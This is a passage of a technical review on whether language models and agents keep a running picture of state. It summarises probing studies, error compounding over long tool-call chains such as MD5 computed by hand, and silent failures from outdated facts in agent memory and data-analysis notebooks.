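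In models with the parity shortcut, probes could decode parity from the early layers onward. In the others, they could decode it only at the last layer or not at all. In both kinds of model, the share of arrangements that a probe could decode grew roughly exponentially with depth, as expected if each layer doubles the number of merged updates. Patching gave matching patterns. Li and colleagues found no sign that any model simulated the updates one at a time, although they caution that other mechanisms could produce the same results as the two algorithms.

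The algorithm a model learned depended mainly on its architecture and starting weights, but sometimes changing only the order of the training data changed the algorithm. Models that used the plain scan tended to do better on longer sequences. Both kinds were accurate up to a certain length, usually close to the length of their training sequences, and much less accurate beyond it.

Past that point, a model may still have part of the answer. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained a small transformer on rearrangements of four objects for five million steps. It could reliably give the exact arrangement for only the first nine updates. Between 17 and 100 updates, it still got the parity right 99.67% of the time. Knowing the parity narrows the 24 possible arrangements to 12, and when the model had the parity right, it picked the correct arrangement 8.28% of the time,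 about what guessing would give. Such a model would pass a test of parity alone, and its exact answers would look as definite as they did in the first nine updates.

Zhang and Li also studied recurrent networks. They replaced part of one network's stored state with the same part from a different sequence, then gave the network further updates. Its later predictions followed the other sequence, at least as far as the group of possible arrangements that this part encodes. So that network did keep a running picture and used it to make predictions.

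### Boxes whose contents change

Lists of permutations are very different from what agents read, and Li and colleagues leave open whether models use the same algorithms for situations described in ordinary language. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied short English texts about seven boxes. Each text lists what is in each box, gives instructions to add objects, remove them or move them between boxes, and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the", which the model has to complete. If Box 1 starts with a peach, and a watch is then added and an apple moved there from Box 0, the right answer is the peach, the watch and the apple.

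The models were CodeLlama-13B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-70B, which date from 2023 and 2024 and are much weaker than current ones. In the main experiments they had to answer immediately, without worked examples or chain of thought.

The researchers trained probes on the activations at the final "the", just before the model names the first object. "Global" probes predicted which box each object was in, if any. "Local" probes predicted only whether an object was in the box named in the question. To exclude the easy cases, the researchers counted only objects mentioned in the text. In CodeLlama-13B, the global probes stayed below 0.3, where chance is about 0.12, and the local probes reached nearly 0.9, where chance is about 0.5. A third set of probes could identify which objects the text had mentioned. So the model had information about the other objects at that point, but not in a form that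 let a linear probe assign them to boxes. Llama-3.1-70B gave a similar result.

The local score is less impressive than it looks, because most of the mentioned objects are not in the box in question. The probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they reported were actually there. Similar probes trained on the box numbers in the earlier instructions found only 29% of the objects, and only 13% of their reports were correct. The model seems to combine the information about a box's contents only after the question has named that box.

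The model might still go through the changes one after another in successive layers at that last word. In that case, the box's earlier contents should be decodable in earlier layers than its final contents. Tang and colleagues checked cases that the models had answered correctly and found that earlier and final contents were decodable around the same layers, which suggests that the model collects all the relevant instructions in parallel.

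The researchers patched individual attention heads (the separate units of a layer's attention mechanism) to trace how the model handles a "put" instruction. Some heads connect the box number in the question with its earlier mentions and pass on the position of the object named there. Later heads copy the object from that position into the answer. The model looks up the object in the text, much as it would if the boxes' contents had never changed.

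### A removal that applies everywhere

This kind of lookup would also find objects that the text later removes, so the model needs some way to leave them out of its answer. Tang and colleagues found a signal, which they call a "remove tag", in the activations at the removed object's name and at the box number that follows it. When they erased the signal at the object's name, the model listed the object again. Erasing it at the box number had no such effect. The signal that the model uses therefore marks the object as removed but doesn't record which box it was removed from.

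In the original texts each object is in only one place, so this shortcut doesn't cause errors there. The researchers wrote three new tests, with 300 texts each, in which it should cause errors. The table shows how often the models wrongly left the object out.

| Test | Example | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from a box the object isn't in | The hat is in Box 3, the text removes it from Box 0, and the question is about Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
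| The same kind of object in two boxes | There are pills in Boxes 0 and 3, the text removes the one in Box 0, and the question is about Box 3 | 56% | 27% |
| An object that comes back | The text removes the peach from Box 1 and puts it in Box 0, and the question is about Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the remove tag brought the object back in 59% to 74% of the failures in the first two tests, so the tag was probably the main cause of those failures. Erasing it helped less in the third test, where the model also had to get the order of the instructions right, but the larger model rarely failed that test.

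Agents often meet similar situations. For example, a project may have a file called "config" in each of two folders, and an agent may delete one of them. If its model used the same shortcut, the agent could report that both were gone, even though the tool's replies were correct.

However, the models were not good at the basic task. CodeLlama-13B correctly listed the full contents of a non-empty box in fewer than 30% of cases, regardless of how many changes the box had gone through. Llama-3.1-70B managed 26% to 56% without worked examples, and 55% to 92% when the prompt included two worked examples that covered every box. The probes tested the models without examples, so the missing global picture may partly reflect poor performance, and a better model might have one. Still, in several families of models, removing an object from an irrelevant box usually made that object a less likely answer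 than the other objects, even when the prompt included examples.

High accuracy also wouldn't show that a model keeps a running picture of the world. *Entity tracking emerges* found that large enough models beat people at following characters and objects through naturalistic stories, but a model could also do that by retrieving the right details from the text.

### Where a picture does appear

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, found something much closer to a running estimate. They gave models long strings of letters from hidden Markov models, which are simple random machines that emit a letter at each step and may change their hidden state. To predict the next letter as well as possible, an observer needs the belief $b_t$ from the first section, which gives a probability for each hidden state. For example, a made-up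 machine might have two hidden states, one that emits F 90% of the time and one that emits it 50% of the time. If both are equally likely at first, a single F raises the probability of the first state to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.25), or about 64%, and every further letter shifts it again.

The researchers used six openly available models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4, and 40 machines. The models got 20,000 letters with no explanation or extra training. Over the last 5,000 letters, linear probes at the best layer recovered the correct belief with an $R^2$ of 0.83 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always giving the average. Probes trained on shuffled beliefs failed. When the researchers altered the activations to encode a different belief, the models' next-letter predictions moved to match it, which shows that these activations affect what the models do.

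This is good evidence that models can form a belief about something hidden, but it is less clear that they carry that belief forward over a long time. Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as well as an observer who remembers only the last three to five letters, although its activations contained more information than its predictions showed. The model could have recomputed much of its belief from recent text at every step. The researchers also chose machines whose output the models could predict well. Finally, the belief determines the probabilities of the next letter, so changing one also changes the other, and it is hard to tell which the model was using.

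Models can also learn part of a picture from training on actions alone. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) trained Gemma-2-9B to write plans for two classic planning problems, including Blocksworld, in which a robot arm stacks blocks. In training, the basic versions of the model were given only the start, the goal and a list of valid actions, without the intermediate states. Probes still detected almost perfectly whether a possible next action was valid and whether the arm was empty. They did poorly at detecting which block was on top of which, and those facts would make up most of a picture of the blocks. Part of the difference may be because each of those facts is rarely true, which makes a probe harder to train.

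Some of Emami and colleagues' results suggest that the planners often don't use the decodable facts, though the researchers did not test this. In models trained on optimal plans, probes separated valid actions from invalid ones almost perfectly, but the models' own output probabilities ranked every valid action above every invalid one in only 9% of Blocksworld tests. Models trained on random sequences of actions did so in 80%. On problems larger than any in training, these models never reached the goal, although the validity of actions was still decodable.

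Only one of these studies looked at an agent that reasons in writing. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, navigate grid mazes. The prompt always showed the whole grid. A small neural network identified the contents of each cell from the model's activations with about 70% to 75% accuracy, compared with 39% for a linear probe. The decoded maps showed roughly where the agent and the goal were but were poor on walls. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one, so the agent's mistakes partly fit its imprecise map.

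After the model had written out its reasoning, the accuracy of the decoded map dropped from 75% to 60%, while its next move became easier to decode. Changing the activations in a single layer, at the places where the researchers had read the map, did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers changed all layers at once, either at the grid's tokens or just before the move. This would make sense if the model mostly rereads the grid in its prompt instead of relying on a stored copy, though the researchers describe these tests as preliminary.

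### Do these findings conflict?

These experiments mostly place different demands on the models. In the letter experiments, the next letter always depends on the hidden state, so predicting each token tests whether the model knows that state. Li and colleagues trained their models to output the arrangement after every update. In the box texts, the model doesn't need to know what any box contains until the last sentence, and it can't tell in advance which box the question will be about. If it kept track of all seven boxes, most of that work would go unused.

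Whether the text contains the answer also matters. Tang and colleagues suspect that their models don't build up a state because the instructions name every object, so the models can retrieve the names. A machine's hidden mode is never written down, so a model can only infer it. Most agent transcripts resemble the box texts because they contain many file names, order numbers and statuses that a model can copy. A direct test of this explanation would give one model the same stories twice, once with a question after every sentence and once with a question only at the end.

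Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, shows how much results can depend on the probe. Liu tested Qwen2.5-7B on stories about people who carry objects between rooms. A linear probe applied at the end of each sentence identified an object's location only 42% of the time. Liu then built a decoder that estimates where each person is and who holds each object, and carries both estimates forward from sentence to sentence. It then infers each object's location from a fixed rule that a held object is wherever its holder is and an object nobody holds stays where it was.

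This decoder got 98% of the locations right, and 97% when it could use only the sentences so far. A version that applied the same rule but treated each sentence separately got 46%. Apparently, the model's activations made it easy to read what had just happened, and the decoder did most of the tracking across sentences. Liu's result doesn't prove that the model had no picture of its own, since the model could have stored one at other tokens or in a more complicated form.

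### What an overseer can inspect

Suppose an overseer trains a probe to find out what an agent believes is in a folder at step 150, and the probe finds nothing. The agent may still be able to list the files when it needs to, and have no reason to work out the list before then. Even if a probe does find the right contents, the agent may not act on them, as the planners show. A later section covers how well probes detect an agent's actual errors.

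The overseer could ask the agent instead, but the question itself triggers the retrieval. The answer shows what the model infers from the transcript now, when a question names the folder. The model may never have combined those facts when it chose its action at step 150. Two questions about the same folder can also trigger different lookups, and the answers may disagree because there need not be one stored list behind both. A model with a global remove tag might also correctly say that "config" is missing from one folder and then wrongly leave it out of the other.

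An agent that writes down the state as it works leaves a record that overseers can inspect. Writing may also make its lookups more reliable. Tang and colleagues found that information about which box an object had left became harder to decode as the list of instructions grew, and they suggest that chain of thought helps by breaking the task into shorter stretches. But the agent's first list of files comes from the same kind of lookup as any other answer, so its notes will also omit any file that the model wrongly treats as deleted.

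## How many steps can an agent carry exact state?

An agent that writes the state down after every change only has to make one small update at a time. But any update can go wrong, and a 200-step task has 200 of them. How far the agent gets depends on how often a single step fails and how an error affects later steps.

### A constant error rate

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, whatever happened before, and nothing ever corrects a mistake. The chance that it gets $n$ steps right in a row is then $p^n$. With $p = 0.99$, this chance falls below one half at 69 steps and to about 14% at 196 steps, the length of an experiment described below. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to get the *horizon length*, the number of steps at which the chance of a perfect run falls to a chosen level $s$:

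$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Chance that a step is right | Chance of 196 correct steps | Falls below 50% at | Falls below 95% at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 14% | 69 steps | 6 steps |
| 99.9% | 82% | 693 steps | 52 steps |
| 99.99% | 98% | 6,932 steps | 513 steps |

An agent that makes errors a tenth as often can carry exact state for about ten times as many steps. On a benchmark of short questions, this improvement looks like almost no progress, because accuracy rises only from 99% to 99.9%.

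For an overseer, the last column matters more than the 50% mark, because an agent that moves customers' money needs to be right far more than half the time. To have a 99% chance of getting 200 steps right, it can make only about one error in 20,000 steps. Short tests can't establish an error rate that low, since even an agent that gets 1% of steps wrong has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake.

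### Errors that change the odds

Both assumptions behind $p^n$ fail for real agents. An error stays in the context, where it may mislead the model later, and sometimes the agent notices the error and repairs it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, therefore replace the constant error rate with a *hazard* $\lambda_t$, which is the chance that the task fails at step $t$ if it has not failed before. The chance that it has not failed by step $N$ is

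$$S_N = \prod_{t=1}^{N} (1 - \lambda_t)$$

If the hazard is always $1-p$, the chance of getting through $N$ steps is again $p^N$. With a constant hazard of 1%, the chance of getting through 69 steps is about a half. If the hazard instead starts at 1% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point per step, that chance drops to about 4%.

An agent can have an error in its picture of the world without failing its task. It may hold a wrong account balance for 50 steps before acting on it, and it can still recover in the meantime. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently.

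If contaminated runs never recover, only about 11% of all runs have not failed after 100 steps. If contaminated runs have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, that share rises to about 60%. Halving the rate of new errors without any recovery raises it only to about 31%. These rates are illustrative, not measured, but they show why an agent's ability to notice its errors can matter more than a modest improvement in its accuracy.

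Some evidence suggests that errors raise the risk of further errors. Wang and colleagues cite a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. That could mean that some files are hard to edit. They also cite a comparison, with the model and task held fixed, in which a tool call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from the usual path if the previous call had done so. Planting errors, as Sinha and colleagues did, is the cleanest way to separate the effect of an error from the difficulty of the task.

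### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues tested how long a model can keep repeating a step it can do almost perfectly. They gave each model a dictionary pairing five-letter English words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and replied with the new total. If the total was 40 and the next word stood for −15, the right reply was 25. The prompt contained all the knowledge and instructions the model needed for each step, so any failure had to be an error in carrying out the steps.

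The researchers first tested models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them write out any reasoning. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of a faultless run fell below 50% within 15 turns. Its accuracy on single turns fell as the task went on. With a constant error rate, that result would mean an accuracy of at most 95.5% per turn, well below what the model achieved at the start.

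To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so a longer context lowers accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the researchers planted more errors. They call this second effect *self-conditioning*, because the model's output depends on its own past mistakes. A language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong totals may make another wrong total more likely.

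Larger models stayed accurate over more turns. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 if their history was correct. But errors planted in that history still lowered their accuracy, so size alone did not eliminate self-conditioning.

The Qwen3 models have a thinking mode in which they write out reasoning before each answer, a habit reinforced in training. In this mode, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not stop earlier errors from lowering their accuracy, so the training may matter as well as the written reasoning. The set-up also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the researchers noticed that the models did not refer back to their old answers when they reasoned about a new one.

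For this result, a turn counted as correct if the model properly updated its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. A model can therefore stop making new errors and still report a wrong total at the end.

Other remedies worked less well. Telling models to recheck their total at every turn improved the Gemma3 models' accuracy at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner and their accuracy then collapsed. The thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the recheck itself. Showing a model only its most recent turns did help with a running total, because the last answer contains everything needed for the next one, but an agent that can no longer see its early steps may lose facts it needs later.

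Sinha and colleagues also measured the longest list of words, given in a single message, that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, no model tested could handle more than six words. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps, if errors are independent. These models are from 2025, and later ones may do better.

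However, it is easier to track state through a list in one message than through a long session in which each step arrives after the model has answered the previous one. Running totals are also among the easier kinds of state to track, as the second section explained. The researchers therefore repeated the test with products of small matrices, where the order matters. No model could reliably multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, which again helped a great deal.

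Self-conditioning also seems to occur in more realistic tasks, though the evidence is weaker. The researchers read records of failed agent runs and judged that something similar had happened in about 48% of failures in a household simulation, 33% in a shopping task and 20% in a test of general assistants. Which step was wrong in such records is often a matter of opinion, and the researchers did not control what else was in the history.

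### MD5 by hand

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested whether an agent could carry exact state through a long chain of tool calls. The agent had to compute MD5, a function that turns a message into a string of 32 hexadecimal digits called a digest. Changing a single bit anywhere in the calculation gives a completely different digest, so an agent can't guess the answer or get it nearly right. Pai and Xian also avoided well-known messages whose digests the model might have memorised.

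For a short message, MD5 keeps four numbers of 32 bits each, called words and labelled $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and updates them in 64 rounds. Each round takes three tool calls. The agent looks up the round's constants, has a tool combine three of the words, and has another tool mix the result into a new value $b'$. It then has to rearrange the words itself:

$$(a, b, c, d) \leftarrow (d, b', b, c)$$

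Two setup calls and two finishing calls bring the total to 196. The tools do all the arithmetic without error. The agent only has to make the calls in the right order and copy the right numbers into them. About a third of the calls need only the round number, so the exact words matter in the rest.

The model was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that uses about 5.5 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token. The researchers ran it through two commercial providers.

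| Provider | Correct digest | Wrong digest | No digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 21 | 13 | 71 |
| Groq | 0 | 2 | 71 |

Pai and Xian describe this as success on a majority of completed runs. That is true on Fireworks, where 21 of 34 digests (62%) were right. But a run counts as completed only if it produced a digest, so the figure excludes every session in which the agent got stuck in a loop or gave up. The success rate across all 105 Fireworks sessions is 20%. That is probably too low, because it counts as failures some sessions that the researchers aborted during development. The model's real success rate on this provider is between these two figures, and the counts are provisional.

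Someone deciding whether to give the agent such a task should care about the sessions that ended without a digest. An overseer who already has a digest can ignore those sessions, because a missing answer is easy to notice. That overseer should care more that 13 of the 34 digests were wrong, because a wrong digest looks exactly like a right one.

Even so, success rates of 62% and 20% over 196 calls are higher than $p^n$ predicts for a model that gets 99% of its steps right. They correspond to one error in about 400 calls and one in about 120.

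The researchers compared each call with the correct calculation, so they could find the exact point where a run went wrong. The most common new error was putting the four words in the wrong order. Suppose the words are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the new value is 9. The agent should continue with 4, 9, 2, 3. If it writes 4, 9, 3, 2 instead, the next tool call will correctly process the wrong numbers, and so will every call after it. As with the swapped files in the second section, no later update removes the error.

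Some agents also lost their place. In seven long runs, the agent jumped from round 39 to round 48, which didn't happen in any successful run. MD5 changes its formula every 16 rounds, and rounds 40 to 47 are the second half of one of these blocks, so the agent may have treated the block as finished too early. The tools' replies contained nothing that would have revealed the mistake.

The results also depended heavily on whether the provider kept the model's reasoning, which the model writes in a separate channel. Some providers send this text back to the model on the next turn, and others drop it. When the researchers dropped it, the same model with the same prompt and input usually failed. When they put the same text back in the visible part of the conversation, the agent still broke down, usually within the first 12 to 24 calls, so the loss of information can't be the whole explanation.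 Perhaps the model has learned to rely on notes only when they appear in their usual place.

This seems to conflict with the running totals, where the Qwen3 models did well without their earlier reasoning, but the tasks differ in what remains visible. A model that adds up numbers can find its latest total in its last answer, while the MD5 agent has to work out from a series of tool calls which number now belongs to which letter. An overseer who tests an agent with one provider and deploys it with another may therefore get quite different abilities from the same model.

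In a harder version, the researchers replaced the exact tools with copies of the same model. Three copies worked separately on each operation, and the majority answer counted. If each copy is wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two of three are wrong about 0.03% of the time, which extends the 50% horizon from 69 steps to about 2,300.

Voting fixed most of the arithmetic slips, but it did not help when the main agent passed on the wrong words. Sinha and colleagues found that voting made running totals only slightly more accurate. In their test, every vote came from a model reading the same history, which may have led to the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues report that other researchers kept a task going for a million steps by splitting it into small pieces, checking each for errors and voting on the results.

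### A counter that extra text can break

A step that a model always gets right in one setting can fail in another. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process 400 records one at a time, with thinking turned off. For each record, the model had to write how many records it had seen so far, copy a code, add two numbers and repeat a random token. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. Serval scored each part separately.

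The small model made no counting errors in 20 runs of 400 steps on each of two machines. Larger models lost their running total within 15 steps, possibly because looking up a number and adding it to a total is much harder than adding one to the last number. But a bigger model isn't always more reliable even at counting, since the 32-billion-parameter version miscounted in 2 of 20 runs.

When the task was to recognise duplicates, the chance of a first error at each step rose from about 0.2% before step 200 to 1.1% after it. The model did not get worse at spotting repeats at a given distance, but late in the run some repeats lay 150 or 300 records back. It also reported new codes as old ones 39 times after step 200, compared with once before. The chance of a first error can therefore rise because the task gets harder as the history grows, without any self-conditioning.

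Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant text before each new record. The counter now failed in all 20 runs on both machines, and on one of them 63% of lines contained a wrong count. The model still added the two numbers in each record about as well as before. A list of the codes seen so far, meant to help, made the model better at recognising duplicates but also broke the counter in all 20 runs, typically much sooner than the irrelevant text did.

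Agents often work under similar conditions, because their harness may add retrieved documents, memories or reminders before each step. If a developer adds such text and tests only whether the agent finds more facts, they could miss that the agent has started to lose count.

In a follow-up, Serval removed the extra text and made one of the model's own counts ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When software supplied the correct count before every later record, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs.

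The reminder also countered the effect of irrelevant text. Over 200 steps, the model miscounted in 15 of 20 runs with irrelevant text alone and in none with the reminder added. A neutral message of the same length didn't help, so the extra words alone can't explain the effect. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. The model then kept the correct count to the end in four of the 15 runs where it had miscounted. In most of the others, it never recovered or soon lost count again.

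These results come from one simple task and one small model run without thinking, so newer agents may be less fragile. The reminders were also always right, because the test software had the true count. Software can easily count records, but correctly summarizing everything an agent has changed in a customer's account is harder.

### Long logs and newer models

The tests so far used short steps and mostly older or smaller models. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models, including several leading ones from mid-2026, on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. Six of its twelve tasks require state tracking. In one, balls lie under cups on 100 tables, the text describes many swaps, and the model must say where the balls on one table ended up. In others, it tracks piles of coins, a market's list of open orders, or the contents of files across a series of real code changes.

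The next table gives average scores on the six state-tracking tasks, in standard deviations from the average over all 30 models and six input lengths. The baseline is a simple guess that ignores most of the text, such as assuming that each pile still has the coins it started with.

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.07 | 1.45 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.97 | 1.32 | 1.09 |
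| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.92 | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.04 | 1.70 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.04 | 1.18 | 0.52 |
| Baseline | −0.16 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

The five models score almost the same at 8,000 tokens but very differently at 128,000. At 512,000 tokens they still find facts in the text almost perfectly, but on the cups, coins and market tasks they often do no better than the baseline, and sometimes worse. Doing well at finding facts in a long text is therefore little evidence that a model can work out the current state from it.

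These lengths are hard to convert into steps. If a swap takes about 20 tokens, 512,000 tokens contain some 25,000 swaps, but only about 250 of them concern the table in the question. A model could ignore the rest, but many open models wrote out every swap and reached their output limit before answering. Qwen3.5, for instance, was on swap 817 when it reached its limit. Raising the limit from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens sometimes helped, but raising it further to 32,000 did not.

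Yen and colleagues also made the coin task harder by raising the share of swaps from 10% to 90%. At shorter lengths, scores fell by as much as half, which fits the theory that swaps are harder to track than sums. In the market task, listing the orders backwards made almost no difference to most models' scores. If a model had updated its picture of the market order by order, we might expect the reversal to lower its scores.

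These scores understate what a well-equipped agent can do. The researchers told the models not to use code, and ran the leading ones at medium reasoning effort on 50 examples per task. An agent allowed to run code could write a short program to track every swap exactly. The results matter most when the state changes aren't in a form a program can read, as in a long correspondence where a customer keeps changing an order.

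### Is there a fixed horizon?

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argue that transformers hit a limit after a certain number of reasoning steps. In their main test, a model receives two arrangements of up to 16 objects and must turn one into the other by swapping neighbours. The depth of a puzzle is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. Across twelve models, measured accuracy fell below 50% at a depth of between 19 and 31. The newest model, Claude Opus 4.5, crossed that threshold at 27, and the much smaller o3-mini at 31.

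To explain the decline, the researchers assume that the error rate rises in a straight line with each step of reasoning:

$$\epsilon(d) = \epsilon_0 + \gamma \frac{d}{L_{\text{eff}}}$$

Here $\epsilon_0$ is the error rate at the start, and $\gamma / L_{\text{eff}}$ is how much it rises per step. If we add up these error rates, the chance of $m$ correct steps is at most

$$\exp\left(-m\epsilon_0 - \frac{\gamma\, m(m+1)}{2L_{\text{eff}}}\right)$$

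For GPT-4o, the formula uses a starting error rate of 2% that rises by 0.1 percentage points per step. It predicts scores of 77% at depth 10 and 34% at depth 30, and GPT-4o actually scored 78% and 34%. The predicted score falls to 50% at a depth of about 22, compared with about 35 if the error rate stayed at 2%.

The researchers chose these numbers to fit the same accuracy curve, so the close match shows only that a rising error rate can describe the data. The formula did not predict the horizon in advance. The data also determine only the ratio $\gamma / L_{\text{eff}}$, and the researchers set the two separate values by assumption. Finally, the formula limits the chance of a run without any errors, but the test checked only whether the final arrangement was right.

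Other parts of the argument are also uncertain. Guo and colleagues suggest that the error rate rises because the model's attention spreads over more text. They measured such a spread in open models, but it accounts for only about 11% of the rise that their explanation requires. They also report that the horizon grows with the square root of a model's width, but this is based on four models, and a rule based on the number of parameters fits them just as well. As evidence that the limit is built in, they report that training an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 worked solutions improved its results on the deeper puzzles by less than one percentage point. However, this was only one small model, and more training might help.

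The range of 19 to 31 is also not a limit on an agent's steps, because the model has to find the right swaps in these puzzles as well as keep track of them, so a wrong answer may come from poor planning. In the MD5 experiment, which laid out each move in advance, gpt-oss-120b sometimes carried four long numbers through 64 rounds. The number of steps a model can manage depends on the kind of step and on whether it can read the current state or has to reconstruct it.

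Giving the models a program that solves the puzzle raised their accuracy at depths above 20 from 17–42% to 76–94%. The program was always right, so the remaining failures came from passing information between the model and the program, for instance when the model copied an arrangement incorrectly. An exact tool removes calculation errors, but someone still has to check that the agent gave it the right input and reported the right output.

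## Why does a wrong belief often raise no alarm?

In the MD5 experiment, one misplaced word gave a wrong digest, and anyone with the right digest could tell something had gone wrong. Most of an agent's work has no such check. If an agent enters a bill with yesterday's date by mistake, the accounting program saves it because the date is valid.

Software returns an error when it can't carry out a request, for example because a required field is empty. It usually can't test whether the request was the right one. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes this problem in the airline tasks of τ²-Bench, where the tools carry out any well-formed request, even one to cancel a booking that the airline's policy forbids the agent to cancel. In 78% of the failures on these tasks, the final database was wrong but no tool had returned an error.

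*Look Before You Leap* (2026) distinguishes silent failures, which produce a wrong result without an error, from clean failures, in which the software rejects the action and the agent can try something else. Recovery methods that run only after an error don't run after a silent failure, so the agent's next steps build on the wrong result.

### An old version of a fact

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel for three nights and later changes this to two. Both messages stay in the context. If the agent books three nights, the hotel's website accepts the booking, and the agent can cite the user's original request as support. This is the state drift described in the first section.

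*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* measured how often state drift explains failures on existing tests. The researchers had a language model judge the cause of each failure. It could label a failure as drift only after ruling out other causes, such as a missing fact, a misunderstood question, an answer in the wrong format, or bad reasoning from the current fact.

One of the tests, LongMemEval, consists of questions about a user's past conversations. The researchers used a version whose prompt includes every conversation needed for the answer, so a faulty search can't cause a wrong answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 36 of 306 questions wrong. Judges from two model families both attributed 16 of those failures to drift, or 44% of the failures and about 5% of all questions.

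In one of these cases, a user mentioned a small fish tank once, in the middle of a question about plants. The user later mentioned a second tank and spent a whole conversation on a third. When the user asked how many tanks they had, including the small one, the model answered two instead of three. Two is a plausible number, so the answer doesn't look wrong. The model answered correctly with its written reasoning turned off. On 50 similar questions, it scored 84% with reasoning off and 76% with reasoning on, a difference that could be due to chance.

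The share of failures that the judge attributed to drift varied a lot between tests. In MemoryArena, a set of agent tasks that run over several sessions, it was 63.5% for shopping, 38.5% for web search and 19.0% for travel planning. The most common cause of failure in travel planning was misunderstanding the request. In a customer-service test, the judge attributed 10 of 16 failures to drift.

The researchers treat these rates as upper bounds. Two people checked 12 cases, half of which the researchers had chosen because the judges disagreed about them. The model judge had found drift in six of the 12, while one person found it in one and the other in three. Some of the samples are very small. Although the judges often agreed that a failure was drift, they rarely agreed on why the wrong version had won.

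To control the cause, the researchers built StateMemBench, a set of 234 invented conversations about research projects, shopping and personal finance. Software works out the right answer by replaying every change. It also works out the wrong answer that a reader would give after making a particular mistake. The test has five types of scenario:

| Type | Mistake it is designed to catch |
|---|---|
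| Status | A value has changed, but the reader keeps the earlier one |
| Salience | Nothing has changed, but the reader picks a competing value that the text mentions more often |
| Sequence | An input has changed, but the reader repeats a result worked out from the old input |
| Compound | Several of these mistakes interact |
| Anti-trap | The earlier value still holds, but the reader discards it |

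With the whole conversation in its context and reasoning turned off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 14.9% of the questions correctly. In 64% of cases, it gave the exact wrong answer the software had predicted. The best existing method, which searches the conversation for relevant passages, raised its score to 20.5%.

The researchers' own system, StateMem, raised the score to 36.3%, but the model still got almost two thirds of the questions wrong. StateMem stores each fact separately, marks a fact as superseded when a newer one replaces it, and flags other facts that depend on it. Marking superseded facts produced most of the gain. The gain may be smaller elsewhere, because the researchers designed StateMem around the mistakes the test checks for. On LongMemEval, StateMem did about as well as giving the model the whole conversation.

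Changing the prompt helped more. The researchers gave the model the conversation and asked it to write out the history of each relevant value before answering. On a sample of 60 scenarios, its score rose to between 68% and 75%, depending on which memory system supplied the extra passages. With a similar prompt that asked only for relevant information, it scored between 43% and 57%. So the model could often work out the current value when asked to trace the changes, but it rarely did so by default.

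### Results built on old inputs

A spreadsheet recalculates a total when one of its inputs changes, but a total that an agent has written in its notes stays the same, because its connection to the inputs exists only in the text. If the agent then uses the old total in a budget, an order and an email, all three will agree, so a reader who compares them won't notice the error.

*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies how such errors spread in data analysis. Its 68 tasks average about 33 requests each. The agent writes and runs code in a notebook that keeps its variables from one request to the next. Some requests change a definition permanently, some change it for a single question, and some return to an earlier version. In an analysis of Netflix's markets, for example, request 18 temporarily changes the cutoff for what counts as a long film. If the agent forgets to change it back,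 its code will still run and produce a normal-looking table for every later request.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of five models, got 48% of the requests right. The models' average accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points from the first tenth of a task to the last. Later requests may also be harder, so accumulated errors may not explain the whole decline.

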